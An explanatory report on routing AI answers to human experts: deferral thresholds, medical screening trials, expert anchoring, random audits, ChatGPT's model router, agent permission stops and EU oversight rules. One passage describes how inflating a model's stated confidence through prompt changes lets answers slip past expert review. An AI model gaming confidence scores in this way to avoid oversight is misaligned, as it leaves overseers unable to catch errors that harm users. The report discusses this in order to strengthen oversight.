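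*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows the available experts and their reliability to change from one query to the next. A pharmacist might be available on weekdays and a doctor at weekends. The experts can make mistakes, and some can be larger models. The method's regret grows as *T*^(2/3), or as √*T* under an extra condition on its scores. But the system picks one expert per query and can't pass the question on after seeing that expert's answer, so it is closer to a router than to a cascade. The system also learns whether its own predictions were right, whereas the exam service can't learn this without a review.

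None of these results covers a base model, a large model and a human expert in sequence. Saketos and colleagues make no assumption about how an answer and its confidence level are produced, so their bounds can still apply to part of such a system. If the operator keeps the deferral threshold fixed, the two models act as a single source of answers. Each confidence level then combines the model that gave the final answer with its agreement score. This doubles the number of levels from 21 to 42 and raises the worst-case bound, which grows as √(*KT*), by about 40%.

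KL-PBD could learn when to abstain on each model's answers in this way, but not when to defer, because it never compares what the two models would have done on the same question. The operator would have to set the deferral threshold before launch or learn it from the large model's answers.

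## The human expert's accuracy and workload

The pharmacist in the running example gets 5% of all questions wrong, but the system refers the hard ones. If the pharmacist answered all 1,000 questions, 50 answers would be wrong, and 30 of those could easily be among the 150 questions that the system refers. The pharmacist would then be wrong on 20% of the referred questions and about 2% of the rest.

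The expected loss from an abstention is 0.20 for the pharmacist's time plus the pharmacist's error rate. When the error rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20, this loss rises from 0.25 to 0.40, and the abstention threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.60. The system should now return an answer with a confidence of 0.70 instead of referring it to the pharmacist, because the expected loss is 0.30 for returning it and 0.40 for referring it.

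Hard questions probably also take longer. If a referred question takes four minutes instead of two, the pharmacist's time counts as 0.40 of an error, the penalty for abstaining rises to 0.60, and the threshold falls to 0.40.

A less accurate expert can also make the large model more useful. In the earlier three-tier example, abstaining immediately was the best choice for a base answer with a confidence of 0.30, because it cost 0.25 and deferral cost 0.255. If a less accurate expert raises the cost of abstaining to 0.40, deferral costs 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.39, so the system should try the large model first.

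### Estimating where the expert beats the model

One error rate for all referred questions is still too crude, because the threshold depends on how the expert does on borderline questions. The system should abstain when

1 − *p* > 0.20 + expert's error rate on questions with model confidence *p*.

Suppose the pharmacist is wrong on 10% of questions where the model's confidence is 0.70 and on 30% where it is 0.40. At 0.70, referring the question and accepting the model's answer both have an expected loss of 0.30. At 0.40, the expected loss is 0.50 for referring and 0.60 for accepting. The break-even confidence is therefore 0.70, even if the pharmacist's average error rate on referred questions is 20%.

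Learning to defer estimates this difference case by case. In the standard method, as Dang and colleagues describe it, each training case needs the true answer and every expert's answer. The classifier has one output for each possible answer and one for each expert. Training rewards the correct answer. It also rewards choosing an expert, but only if the expert was right, and the reward is smaller when the expert's fee is higher. The classifier therefore learns to prefer the pharmacist on the kinds of question where the pharmacist does well and the classifier does not.

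An operator should check how such a method scales its costs. Dang and colleagues divide the expert's costs by 1.2 when the fee is 0.20, so that they never exceed 1, but leave the cost of a model's mistake at 1. A pharmacist with a 20% error rate then appears to cost 0.33 instead of 0.40, so the system refers too many cases to the pharmacist.

With a rented language model, the operator can make the comparison at each confidence level instead. Suppose the model has a confidence near 0.60 on 40 labelled questions, and it gets 24 right while the pharmacist gets 34 right. The pharmacist's lead of 25 percentage points exceeds the fee of 20 points. But if only the pharmacist was right on 13 of the questions and only the model on 3, the standard error of the lead is 9 points, which is too large to establish that the lead exceeds the fee. The true answers also have to come from someone other than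 this pharmacist.

### CoDoC and past readings of medical images

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) applies this comparison to image classifiers, not language models. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023) tests it on breast cancer and tuberculosis screening.

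CoDoC learns from past cases in four steps:

1. Record the classifier's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis for each case.
2. Sort the cases into four groups by diagnosis and clinician's decision, and estimate how common each score is in each group.
3. For each score, calculate the clinician's advantage over the classifier, with a chosen weight on missed disease relative to false alarms.
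4. Refer new cases whose scores fall where the clinician has the advantage.

The second step smooths the data so that a few unusual cases don't determine the result. This did about as well as an ordinary search for thresholds on large datasets, and better with fewer than 1,000 cases.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. In British screening, two readers assess each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening clears.

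| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

CoDoC passed uncertain cases to the double-reading process and cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The version tuned for specificity beat double reading on both sensitivity and specificity. The version tuned for sensitivity would have found about 14 more cancers but raised about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues count its specificity as no worse because they allow a margin of five percentage points, which is generous when the difference affects so many healthy women.

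The tuberculosis test covered chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka and five commercial classifiers. CoDoC improved specificity for three of the classifiers, but not for the two best. Even when Dvijotham and colleagues fitted CoDoC's rule to the test cases themselves, there was almost no gain for those two. On accuracy alone, a service using either of them has no reason to refer any X-rays to these radiologists based on the classifier's score.

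*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) studied liver disease staging with an image model rather than a language model. It found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the model was better at diagnosing early fibrosis. Combining them reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

CoDoC's results are simulations based on readings that clinicians had made years earlier, when they read all the mammograms in ordinary screening. Clinicians given only the cases that were difficult for a classifier might read them more carefully, more slowly or with more false alarms. In British double reading, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, so the two judgments were not independent.

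### MASAI, a trial with real handovers

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a handover in practice, again with an image classifier rather than a language model. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the classifier's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. The classifier also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

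At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and in the AI group the classifier's risk score determined whether it got a second reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44%. The time saved may be smaller, because the mammograms read twice had the highest risk scores and may take longer to read.

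| Result | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, with only 7 more false alarms. But some of those cancers might not have caused symptoms for years, so the researchers also followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which appear between screenings.

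Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Their paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it doesn't establish a decrease. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is right about the count but stronger than the statistics support.

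Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening. With 93 interval cancers instead of 82, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

MASAI is strong evidence that a classifier can safely direct radiologists' time in this setting. The trial can't separate the benefit of the triage from that of the marks on the images, and it doesn't test what happens when no human checks a case.

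### Trials with language models

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to a handover from a language model to a doctor. It tested a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China. PreA took the patient's history, then sent the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, use it with staff support, or not use it. Every patient still saw a specialist, and 111 specialists took part.

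Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used the PreA chatbot alone, 29% less than the 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it. Specialists spent about 0.18 minutes longer reading PreA's reports than the control reports, so they saved about 1.1 minutes per patient overall. The patients spent 3.5 minutes with the chatbot.

Tao and colleagues also looked for signs that specialists had simply adopted PreA's conclusions. A classifier could not reliably tell notes written with PreA from notes written without it, which they call compelling evidence against direct adoption. The evidence seems weaker than that, because a doctor who copied a wrong diagnosis would still write a normal-looking note. PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialists' in 67% of cases and disagreed in at most 6%. The remaining cases had no specialist's note to compare. Such high agreement could mean that PreA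 was usually right or that specialists followed it.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a more formal handover. A language model called g-AMIE interviews actors playing patients, and a physician then edits and approves the notes and the message to the patient. One comparison group consists of early-career physicians, and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both groups work under the same restrictions as g-AMIE.

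*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients. Clinical officers handled each case from start to finish, and a language model assisted them in one of the two groups. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the control group, and the difference was not significant after adjustment.

None of these three designs uses a confidence threshold to decide which patients see a human, so they don't show whether a language model can choose the right cases to refer. That choice is hard to judge even in a simulation. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests language models on synthetic medical cases. It counts a referral as a non-decision instead of a correct action because there is no clinically validated label for when a referral is appropriate.

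### Showing the expert the model's answer

CoDoC's clinicians read referred images without seeing the classifier's opinion. An experiment with dermatology questions shows the risk of passing on the model's answer as a starting point, which many services would find natural.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians on 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model system that cites sources. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

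How they used the advice depended on whether at least one source seemed to support it.

| Physician's behaviour | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong one | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

The lower row is based on only 48 decisions. The physicians also judged the support themselves, so the difference may partly reflect how convincing the wrong answers were. Even so, a wrong answer with a plausible citation seems much more dangerous than one without.

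In Chanda and colleagues' study, CORA's advice helped physicians overall because CORA was usually right when they disagreed. On questions where a model abstains, it is less likely to be right when it disagrees with the expert. Suppose a pharmacist is right on 80% of these questions and the model on 45%, with independent mistakes. Only the model is right on 9%, and only the pharmacist is right on 44%. The physicians in the study adopted CORA's right answer 64% of the time when their own was wrong, and gave up their own right answer 35% of the time when CORA was wrong. At those rates, seeing the model's answers would gain the pharmacist about 6 points and lose about 16, lowering accuracy to about 70%.

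Showing the model's answers to pharmacists breaks even when the model is right on 69% of the referred questions. If the abstention threshold is 0.60 and the confidence is calibrated, the model is right on fewer than 60% of them, so the service should not show its answers. Pharmacists who know that the model was unsure may be more sceptical than the physicians in the study, which would reduce the harm. But those physicians had already committed to their own answers, and someone who sees the model's answer first may find it harder to set aside.

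A service can still pass on the patient's history or the relevant documents, but receiving only these may disappoint some experts. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for decisions, 63 valued its preliminary diagnoses, and fewer valued its history-taking.

### Confidence that fits the expert's judgment

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that showing the expert the model's confidence next to its answer can fail as a safeguard, even if the confidence is perfectly calibrated and the expert is rational.

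Suppose a pharmacist approves a prescription only if it has at least a 70% chance of being safe. The model's confidence that it is safe is either 0.4 or 0.6, and the pharmacist's is either low or high. The table shows the true chance of safety for each combination. Each row makes up half of the cases in each column.

| Pharmacist's confidence | Model's confidence 0.4 | Model's confidence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
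| Low | 5% | 60% |
| High | 75% | 60% |

The columns average 40% and 60%, which match the model's confidence values, so the model is calibrated. But to decide well, a confident pharmacist would have to approve the prescription when the model's confidence is 0.4 and reject it at 0.6. A sensible pharmacist wouldn't do this, because higher confidence should never be a reason to reject.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the model's confidence aligned if the true chance of the outcome never falls when the model's confidence, the human's confidence or both rise. Alignment guarantees that some sensible policy is the best one. Multicalibration, which here means calibrating the model's confidence separately for each level of human confidence, is enough to achieve alignment. For the confident pharmacist, it would change the two numbers to 0.75 and 0.60, with the higher number for the safer prescription.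 The system needs the pharmacist's confidence to make this adjustment, so the pharmacist has to record it before seeing the model's.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea with 703 people playing a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. This confidence was a calibrated number built into the game, not a language model's output. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards players saw.

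Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups later made the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. However, these groups also saw different kinds of cards. A cleaner comparison kept the type of cards the same and changed only the AI's confidence, using multicalibration. Multicalibration improved decisions by about 2 points. The evidence for this improvement was strong for players whose first guess was the best one and weak for the others.

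The effect on a real service could be larger or smaller, since a card game requires no expertise. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) also proves that a system can learn the best decision policy more efficiently if alignment is perfect.

### Wrong labels and wrong thresholds

If the service also learns its thresholds from the expert's answers, the expert's mistakes affect other questions as well as the one referred. The guarantees in Saketos et al. don't cover this problem.

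A service that treats the expert's answer as the truth measures agreement instead of accuracy. With four options and independent mistakes,

agreement = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *a*) / 3,

where *m* is the model's accuracy and *a* is the expert's. If the model is right 70% of the time and the pharmacist 80%, they agree on only 58% of questions. With a threshold of 0.60, the service would keep referring questions that it should accept.

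Anchoring, in which the expert's judgment stays close to the model's answer, has the opposite effect. At a confidence level where the model is right only half the time, a pharmacist who doesn't see the model's answers would agree with 43% of them. One who sees them first and changes answers at the rates in Chanda and colleagues' study would agree with 64%. This is above the threshold, so the service would start accepting answers that are wrong half the time. Selective feedback would then hide the mistake. Misconceptions that the expert and the model share do similar damage even without anchoring, because the expert independently confirms the model's error.

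Fatigue makes the accuracy of the labels vary with the time of day. Dang and colleagues mention it as a reason an expert's reliability may drift. If the pharmacist's accuracy fell from 90% in the morning to 75% in the evening, a model with a true accuracy of 70% would appear to be right on 64% of morning questions and 55% of evening ones. The evening labels would lead the service to refer more questions to the pharmacist, which would lengthen the queue and add to the workload that caused the fatigue.

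If the expert's accuracy is known, the operator can solve the formula for *m*, the model's accuracy. In the first example, 58% agreement implies a model accuracy of 70%, though this estimate needs about twice as many reviews to be as precise as one from perfect labels. The correction fails when the expert and the model tend to make the same mistakes, which is a risk on hard questions.

### Measuring the expert

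The operator can measure the pharmacist's accuracy by drawing 100 referred questions at random and having a panel answer them without seeing the pharmacist's or the model's answers. If the pharmacist got 20 wrong, the estimated error rate is 20%, with a standard error of 4 points. The 95% interval runs from about 12% to 28%, so the abstention threshold could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.68. A smaller sample would widen that range and be of little use for setting the threshold.

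A cheaper way to estimate pharmacists' error rate is to have a second pharmacist answer the same questions without seeing the first one's answers. When the two disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. If they disagree on 30% of referred questions, their average error rate is at least 15%. A third pharmacist can settle disagreements, but this method misses questions on which the first two make the same mistake.

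A service that shows experts the model's answers can measure anchoring by hiding those answers on a random half of the referred questions. Suppose each half has 200 questions, and experts agree with the model on 43% of them when its answer is hidden and 64% when it is shown. The difference is 21 points with a standard error of 5, which is clear evidence that seeing the answers influences the experts. The operator should then learn thresholds only from the questions where the answer was hidden.

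To measure the effect of fatigue, the operator needs to mix questions with known answers into the queue throughout the shift. The panel's earlier questions are suitable if the pharmacist hasn't seen them, because they are as hard as the ones the pharmacist normally receives. Ten questions a day, at two minutes each, would cost $20 a day. After 20 working days, the operator would have 100 answers from each half of the shift, enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% in the first half to 75% in the second.

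## What the cascade means for human oversight

For every 1,000 questions, the exam service sends 34 wrong answers directly to users. The pharmacist sees none of them, because each was sent once its confidence score cleared a threshold. A better pharmacist would improve the 150 referred answers but not these 34.

In the mathematical model of Saketos and colleagues, the rule for involving an expert uses the confidence level, the length of the queue and the time remaining, but not the question or the answer. The rule therefore treats a question about a child's dose of morphine the same as one about the history of aspirin if the language model's attempts agree equally often and the queue and time remaining are the same.

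A calibrated model still makes confident errors, since one in twenty answers given with 0.95 confidence is wrong. If those errors are unrelated, the operator has at least accounted for them. Repeated errors are more worrying. Suppose a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a drug in June, but the model learned the old one. If it gives the old dose with high confidence, every user who asks about the drug gets the same wrong answer without a human check. System risk is the same for 30 patients on the wrong dose of one drug as for 30 unrelated errors.

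A larger model that checks the base model's answers might catch some of these errors. But both models in Fanconi and van der Schaar's main cascade are Llama models, and models from one developer may have learned the same outdated dose from the same text. A checker from another developer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the base model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong. If the checker misses a fifth of those errors, 2 remain. If it shares the misconceptions behind half of them and misses 90% of that half, while still missing a fifth of the rest, an average of 5.5 remain.

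The design also assumes that nobody manipulates the scores to avoid review. A supplier might earn a fee for each question answered without an expert, or a team might keep rewriting the prompt until referrals fall. If a new prompt adds 0.10 to every stated confidence, answers that used to score 0.68 will clear a threshold of 0.75. The referral rate falls, but the answers are no better. Operators should recalibrate after every prompt change and avoid rewarding a model for a low referral rate.

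### The case for sending doubtful answers to a person

Despite these limits, a cascade can make very good use of a pharmacist's time. Suppose 60 of the 150 withheld answers were wrong. With the 34 accepted errors, that makes 94 errors in 1,000 questions, and the pharmacist had the chance to correct 60 of them. Picking 150 answers at random for review would have caught only about 14 errors.

Reviewing every answer would take more than 33 hours instead of 5, and a person who reads that many mostly correct answers may stop reading closely. But the operator can learn little from the 150 referred answers about how many errors the service accepts, and so needs another way to find out.

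### What a random audit adds

Suppose the service grows to 12,000 questions a day, accepting answers to 10,000 and referring the other 2,000. If 2% of the accepted answers are wrong, 200 errors go out each day. Reviewers who audit a random 1% of accepted answers would check 100 a day and find about two errors.

One day of checks is too few to measure the error rate, because there is a 13% chance of finding no errors. After 30 days, the operator has 3,000 checks and about 60 errors, which puts the error rate between roughly 1.5% and 2.5%.

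If the checks find no errors, the earlier calculation for certifying an error rate simplifies to roughly 3 divided by the number of checks. For example, 300 checks with no errors give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. At 10,000 accepted answers a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 100 errors daily.

An audit can also detect sudden changes in the error rate. Suppose the operator investigates whenever a day's 100 checks contain six or more errors. With a true error rate of 2%, this rule produces a false alarm about once every two months. If a model update raises the error rate to 6%, the rule has a 56% chance of detecting the change on the first day and a 91% chance within three days. Without the audit, the operator could miss the change indefinitely because feedback is selective.

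Each day the audit takes $200 of pharmacist time, which equals the cost of 20 errors, and corrects only about two. Auditing a fixed share of answers also makes regret grow in proportion to the number of queries, much faster than the rates Saketos and colleagues prove for their algorithm. But they assume that accuracy at each confidence level never changes, and the audit is a safeguard in case it does.

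The auditing pharmacist's mistakes matter more here than in ordinary reviews. If the pharmacist is wrong on 2% of these easier questions, 100 checks will produce about four disagreements with the model, and the pharmacist will be wrong in about half of them. A second pharmacist should settle the disagreements, which will amount to only a few questions a day. Neither pharmacist should see the model's answer before giving their own, because they might rely on it too much.

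A 1% sample can easily miss a problem in a small category. If 100 of the 10,000 answers accepted each day concern children's doses, the audit checks about one of them a day. Even if 20% of those answers are wrong, it finds one error every five days on average. The operator could instead check 20 of these answers a day and would find about four errors daily.

### Weighting audited answers

The operator can't estimate the models' error rate by pooling the audited answers with the pharmacist's other reviews, because the two groups had very different chances of selection. Suppose 800 of the 2,000 referred questions had wrong model answers. With the 200 accepted errors, the models made 1,000 errors on 12,000 questions, an error rate of 8.3%. But the operator has labels for only 2,100 questions, 802 of them with wrong answers, so pooling them would give an error rate of 38%.

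To correct this, the operator divides each checked error by the probability that the service would check it:

estimated errors = sum of 1 / (probability of a check), over all errors found.

A referred question is always checked, so it counts once. An audited answer had a 1% chance of being checked, so it counts 100 times, representing itself and 99 unchecked answers. The estimate is 800 + 2 × 100 = 1,000 errors, which is correct. If the service audits one in five answers about children's doses, each audited one counts five times.

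The weighted estimate is right on average but varies a lot from day to day, because each audited error adds 100 to the total. Its standard error is about 140 errors for one day and 26 for a 30-day average. An audited error would also count 100 times as much as a referred one when the system updates its thresholds from feedback, so the system should update on several weeks of audits at once.

The weights also help when the operator fits a single calibration curve to all the labels. Without them, the curve mainly fits the referred answers and may be wrong for the confident ones that go out unchecked. A method that estimates accuracy separately at each confidence level needs no weights if all answers at that level are equally likely to be checked. It still needs audit labels for levels where answers are no longer referred for review.

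Weighting only works if every accepted answer has some chance of being audited and the service records that chance at the time. It fails if staff choose which answers to check, or if they skip audits on busy days and accuracy is different on those days.

### How prices set policy

The threshold formula turns an expert price of 0.25 into an abstention threshold of 0.75, and a price of 0.10 into a threshold of 0.90. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 accepted answers have a confidence between these thresholds, and 80 of them are wrong. Lowering the price to 0.10 sends the pharmacist these 500 extra questions a day. Reviewing them costs $1,000, or $12.50 per error if the pharmacist corrects all 80. If correcting an error is worth $10, the extra reviews aren't worthwhile.

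However, the $10 covers only refunds and corrections, the operator's own costs. If a wrong answer also does $30 of harm to the user, an error costs $40 in total. Two minutes of pharmacist time then equals 0.05 of an error instead of 0.20. Adding 0.05 for the pharmacist's mistakes, as in the original calculation, gives a total of 0.10. The choice between 0.75 and 0.90 therefore depends partly on whether the operator counts the user's losses.

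The algorithms can't determine this, because the prices are inputs to them. A manager who raised the price of asking the expert from 0.10 to 0.25 to save money would remove the human check from 500 answers a day. Neither model would change, so tests of their accuracy would give the same results as before.

It makes sense to treat a price change like any other change in safety policy. The manager who pays for the pharmacist's time should not be able to make the change alone, and someone responsible for users' safety should have to approve it. The operator should estimate in advance how many answers would no longer be reviewed and how many of those are likely to be wrong.

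### Limits on what the system can change

Automatic threshold updates can have the same effect as a price change. Under the adaptive rule described earlier, the threshold could fall from 0.70 to 0.20 over 1,000 accepted answers if nobody complained. A fixed minimum of 0.70 would prevent this. An operator could let the system raise its threshold automatically, as far as the pharmacist's capacity allows, but require a person to approve any reduction of more than 0.02 in a week.

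The minimum review rate needs a separate rule, because a learning algorithm tends to stop requesting reviews once it has enough evidence, and managers will be tempted to drop the audit when the queue is long. Reserving 100 of the pharmacist's 2,100 daily reviews for audits avoids this, though some referred questions will then wait longer.

For some categories, it may be safer to send every question to a person. Suppose a wrong answer about children's doses is acceptable at most once in 1,000 answers. Showing that the models meet this standard would take about 3,000 checked answers with no errors, and a small category might not produce that many before the next model update. Sending all such questions to the pharmacist avoids relying on a score that the operator can't verify. The system still has to recognise these questions, and one about "a 20 kg patient" may not mention a child, so the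 audit should also look for miscategorised questions.

Good records let an operator find out later why a question never reached a person. For each question, the operator should store both models' answers and confidence scores, the model versions, the thresholds and prices in force, the queue length and the probability of an audit. With these records, an operator who discovers the outdated dose can find every user who received it. The operator can also replay past questions to see which ones a different threshold would have sent to the pharmacist.

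### Automatic switching in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. The system was not a cascade and had no human expert. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router considered the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continuously trained the router on users' switches between models, their preferences among responses and the measured correctness of answers.

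The only direct way to test whether an answer was right is to measure its correctness. A user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to switch models and may even prefer that answer to a correct but hesitant one.

Fortune (2025) reported that after GPT-5 launched, developers complained of worse performance, which many blamed on the router, and that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. But the router made reasoning more common. The technology news site The Decoder reports figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that reasoning use rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

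OpenAI later withdrew automatic switching in stages, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record.

| Date | Change to automatic switching |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Ended for the Free and Go plans |
| March 2026 | Became an optional setting on paid plans |
| September 2026 | Ended for the Plus and Pro plans, except for safety |

The reason given in the December note is to maximise choice. The Decoder also cites the cost of reasoning models and an unnamed source who said that the router had reduced daily users because reasoning can take minutes. If that is right, deferral made users wait and drove some away, as well as using more computation.

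Individual users now mostly decide when to use more reasoning. On the Plus and Pro plans, even asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer triggers a switch, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. But users are least likely to ask for more reasoning when a wrong answer looks convincing. OpenAI has also let administrators of enterprise workspaces redirect automatic reasoning requests to a smaller model that uses no credits, though employees could still choose the larger model if their workspace allowed it.

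OpenAI still switches models for safety on the Plus and Pro plans. The October 2025 release notes describe one such rule. OpenAI had been sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, then moved them to an updated fast model that it said did just as well. Like the rule for children's doses, this rule applies to a category of conversation.

The release notes also include an example of why logging changes helps. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two settings because users preferred faster responses. It unintentionally shortened the extended thinking setting as well, and restored it 25 days later. In the meantime, users who had chosen that setting for their hardest questions got less reasoning than they had asked for.

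### Agents that stop to ask

An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as editing files or sending messages. Humans can oversee Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, in several ways. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*, it needs permission to run shell commands, edit files or read files outside its starting directory. Whether it needs permission depends on the type of action, not on the agent's confidence. The agent can also stop to ask a question, and the user can interrupt it at any time.

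Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, in 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This suggests that the agent can recognize its own uncertainty to some degree. But, as Anthropic acknowledges, it doesn't show that the agent stops at the right moments. Testing that would require comparing the steps where the agent stopped with the steps where it would have made a mistake.

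Many of the agent's stops have little to do with doubt about whether an answer is right. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get credentials or access in 12%, and to ask for approval or confirmation before an action in only 11%.

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns (continuous stretches of work by the agent) to about 9%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). These interruptions are much like errors that an audit finds, because a person stepped in without the agent asking. But users don't interrupt at random, so the figures can't be used to estimate how many mistakes they missed.

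Anthropic concludes that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene, rather than require humans to approve every action. Its data support the claim that experienced users supervise differently, but don't establish that they supervise better. Anthropic also sells the agent, and most of the data come from programming, where users can run the code to see if it works.

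On Anthropic's public API, some form of human involvement was present for 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. A cascade would instead aim for more human involvement on complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that involvement may drop because approving each step becomes impractical in long tasks, and because experienced users may take on more of the complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

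### Why actions are harder to judge than answers

Fanconi and van der Schaar assume that each response is either right or wrong, which works poorly for an agent that takes 20 actions in a row. If each action has a 98% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, every action passes a 75% confidence threshold, but the chance that all 20 are right is only 67%. Each action would need about 98.6% confidence for the whole task to reach 75%.

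Mistakes in a sequence are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands the request at the third step may carry out the next 17 steps with high confidence, because each follows correctly from the misunderstanding. An agent can also recover from a mistake, for example by correcting its code after a failed test. The theory of Saketos and colleagues covers neither case, because it assumes that queries are independent.

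A task may also have more than one right action. Twenty attempts to plan the same software could produce 20 different plans, and the agreement score would be low even though all of them would work. When the agent offers a choice between two reasonable approaches, the user's reply is a preference, so it can't serve as a label for whether the agent was right.

Finally, some mistakes are far more serious than others. If asking a person costs $2 and a wrongly deleted database costs $10,000, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.98% confident. No operator could realistically verify a confidence score that precisely, so requiring permission for all deletions is more sensible. According to OpenAI's August 2026 release notes, ChatGPT Work takes this approach and always asks for confirmation before consequential actions such as payments. Actions like these are rare. Anthropic classified only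 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions as irreversible, though that is still about 8,000.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop the system.

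These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as marking exams that determine students' results or triaging emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

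Article 14 requires oversight proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but it doesn't generally require a person to check every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A cascade that returns some answers without review therefore seems compatible with the article in principle.

But a cascade alone probably doesn't meet these requirements. A pharmacist who sees only the referred questions can't notice anomalies among the accepted answers, so the operator needs to audit those answers or use a similar check. Someone also has to be able to reverse an accepted answer after it has gone out. For exam marks, this could mean delaying the results until the audit is done and letting students appeal.

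Raising the abstention threshold above 1 is not enough to stop the system of Saketos and colleagues. It would send all 12,000 daily questions to a pharmacist who can handle 2,100. Once the queue is full, the system goes back to accepting every answer. Stopping it therefore requires allowing the service to leave questions unanswered.

The Act also covers systems that keep learning in use. Selective feedback can cause biased outputs to feed back into later operation, and providers must reduce this risk. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the rules. Changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. A provider could therefore document the range within which the thresholds may move, but would have to consider a new assessment before letting them move outside it.
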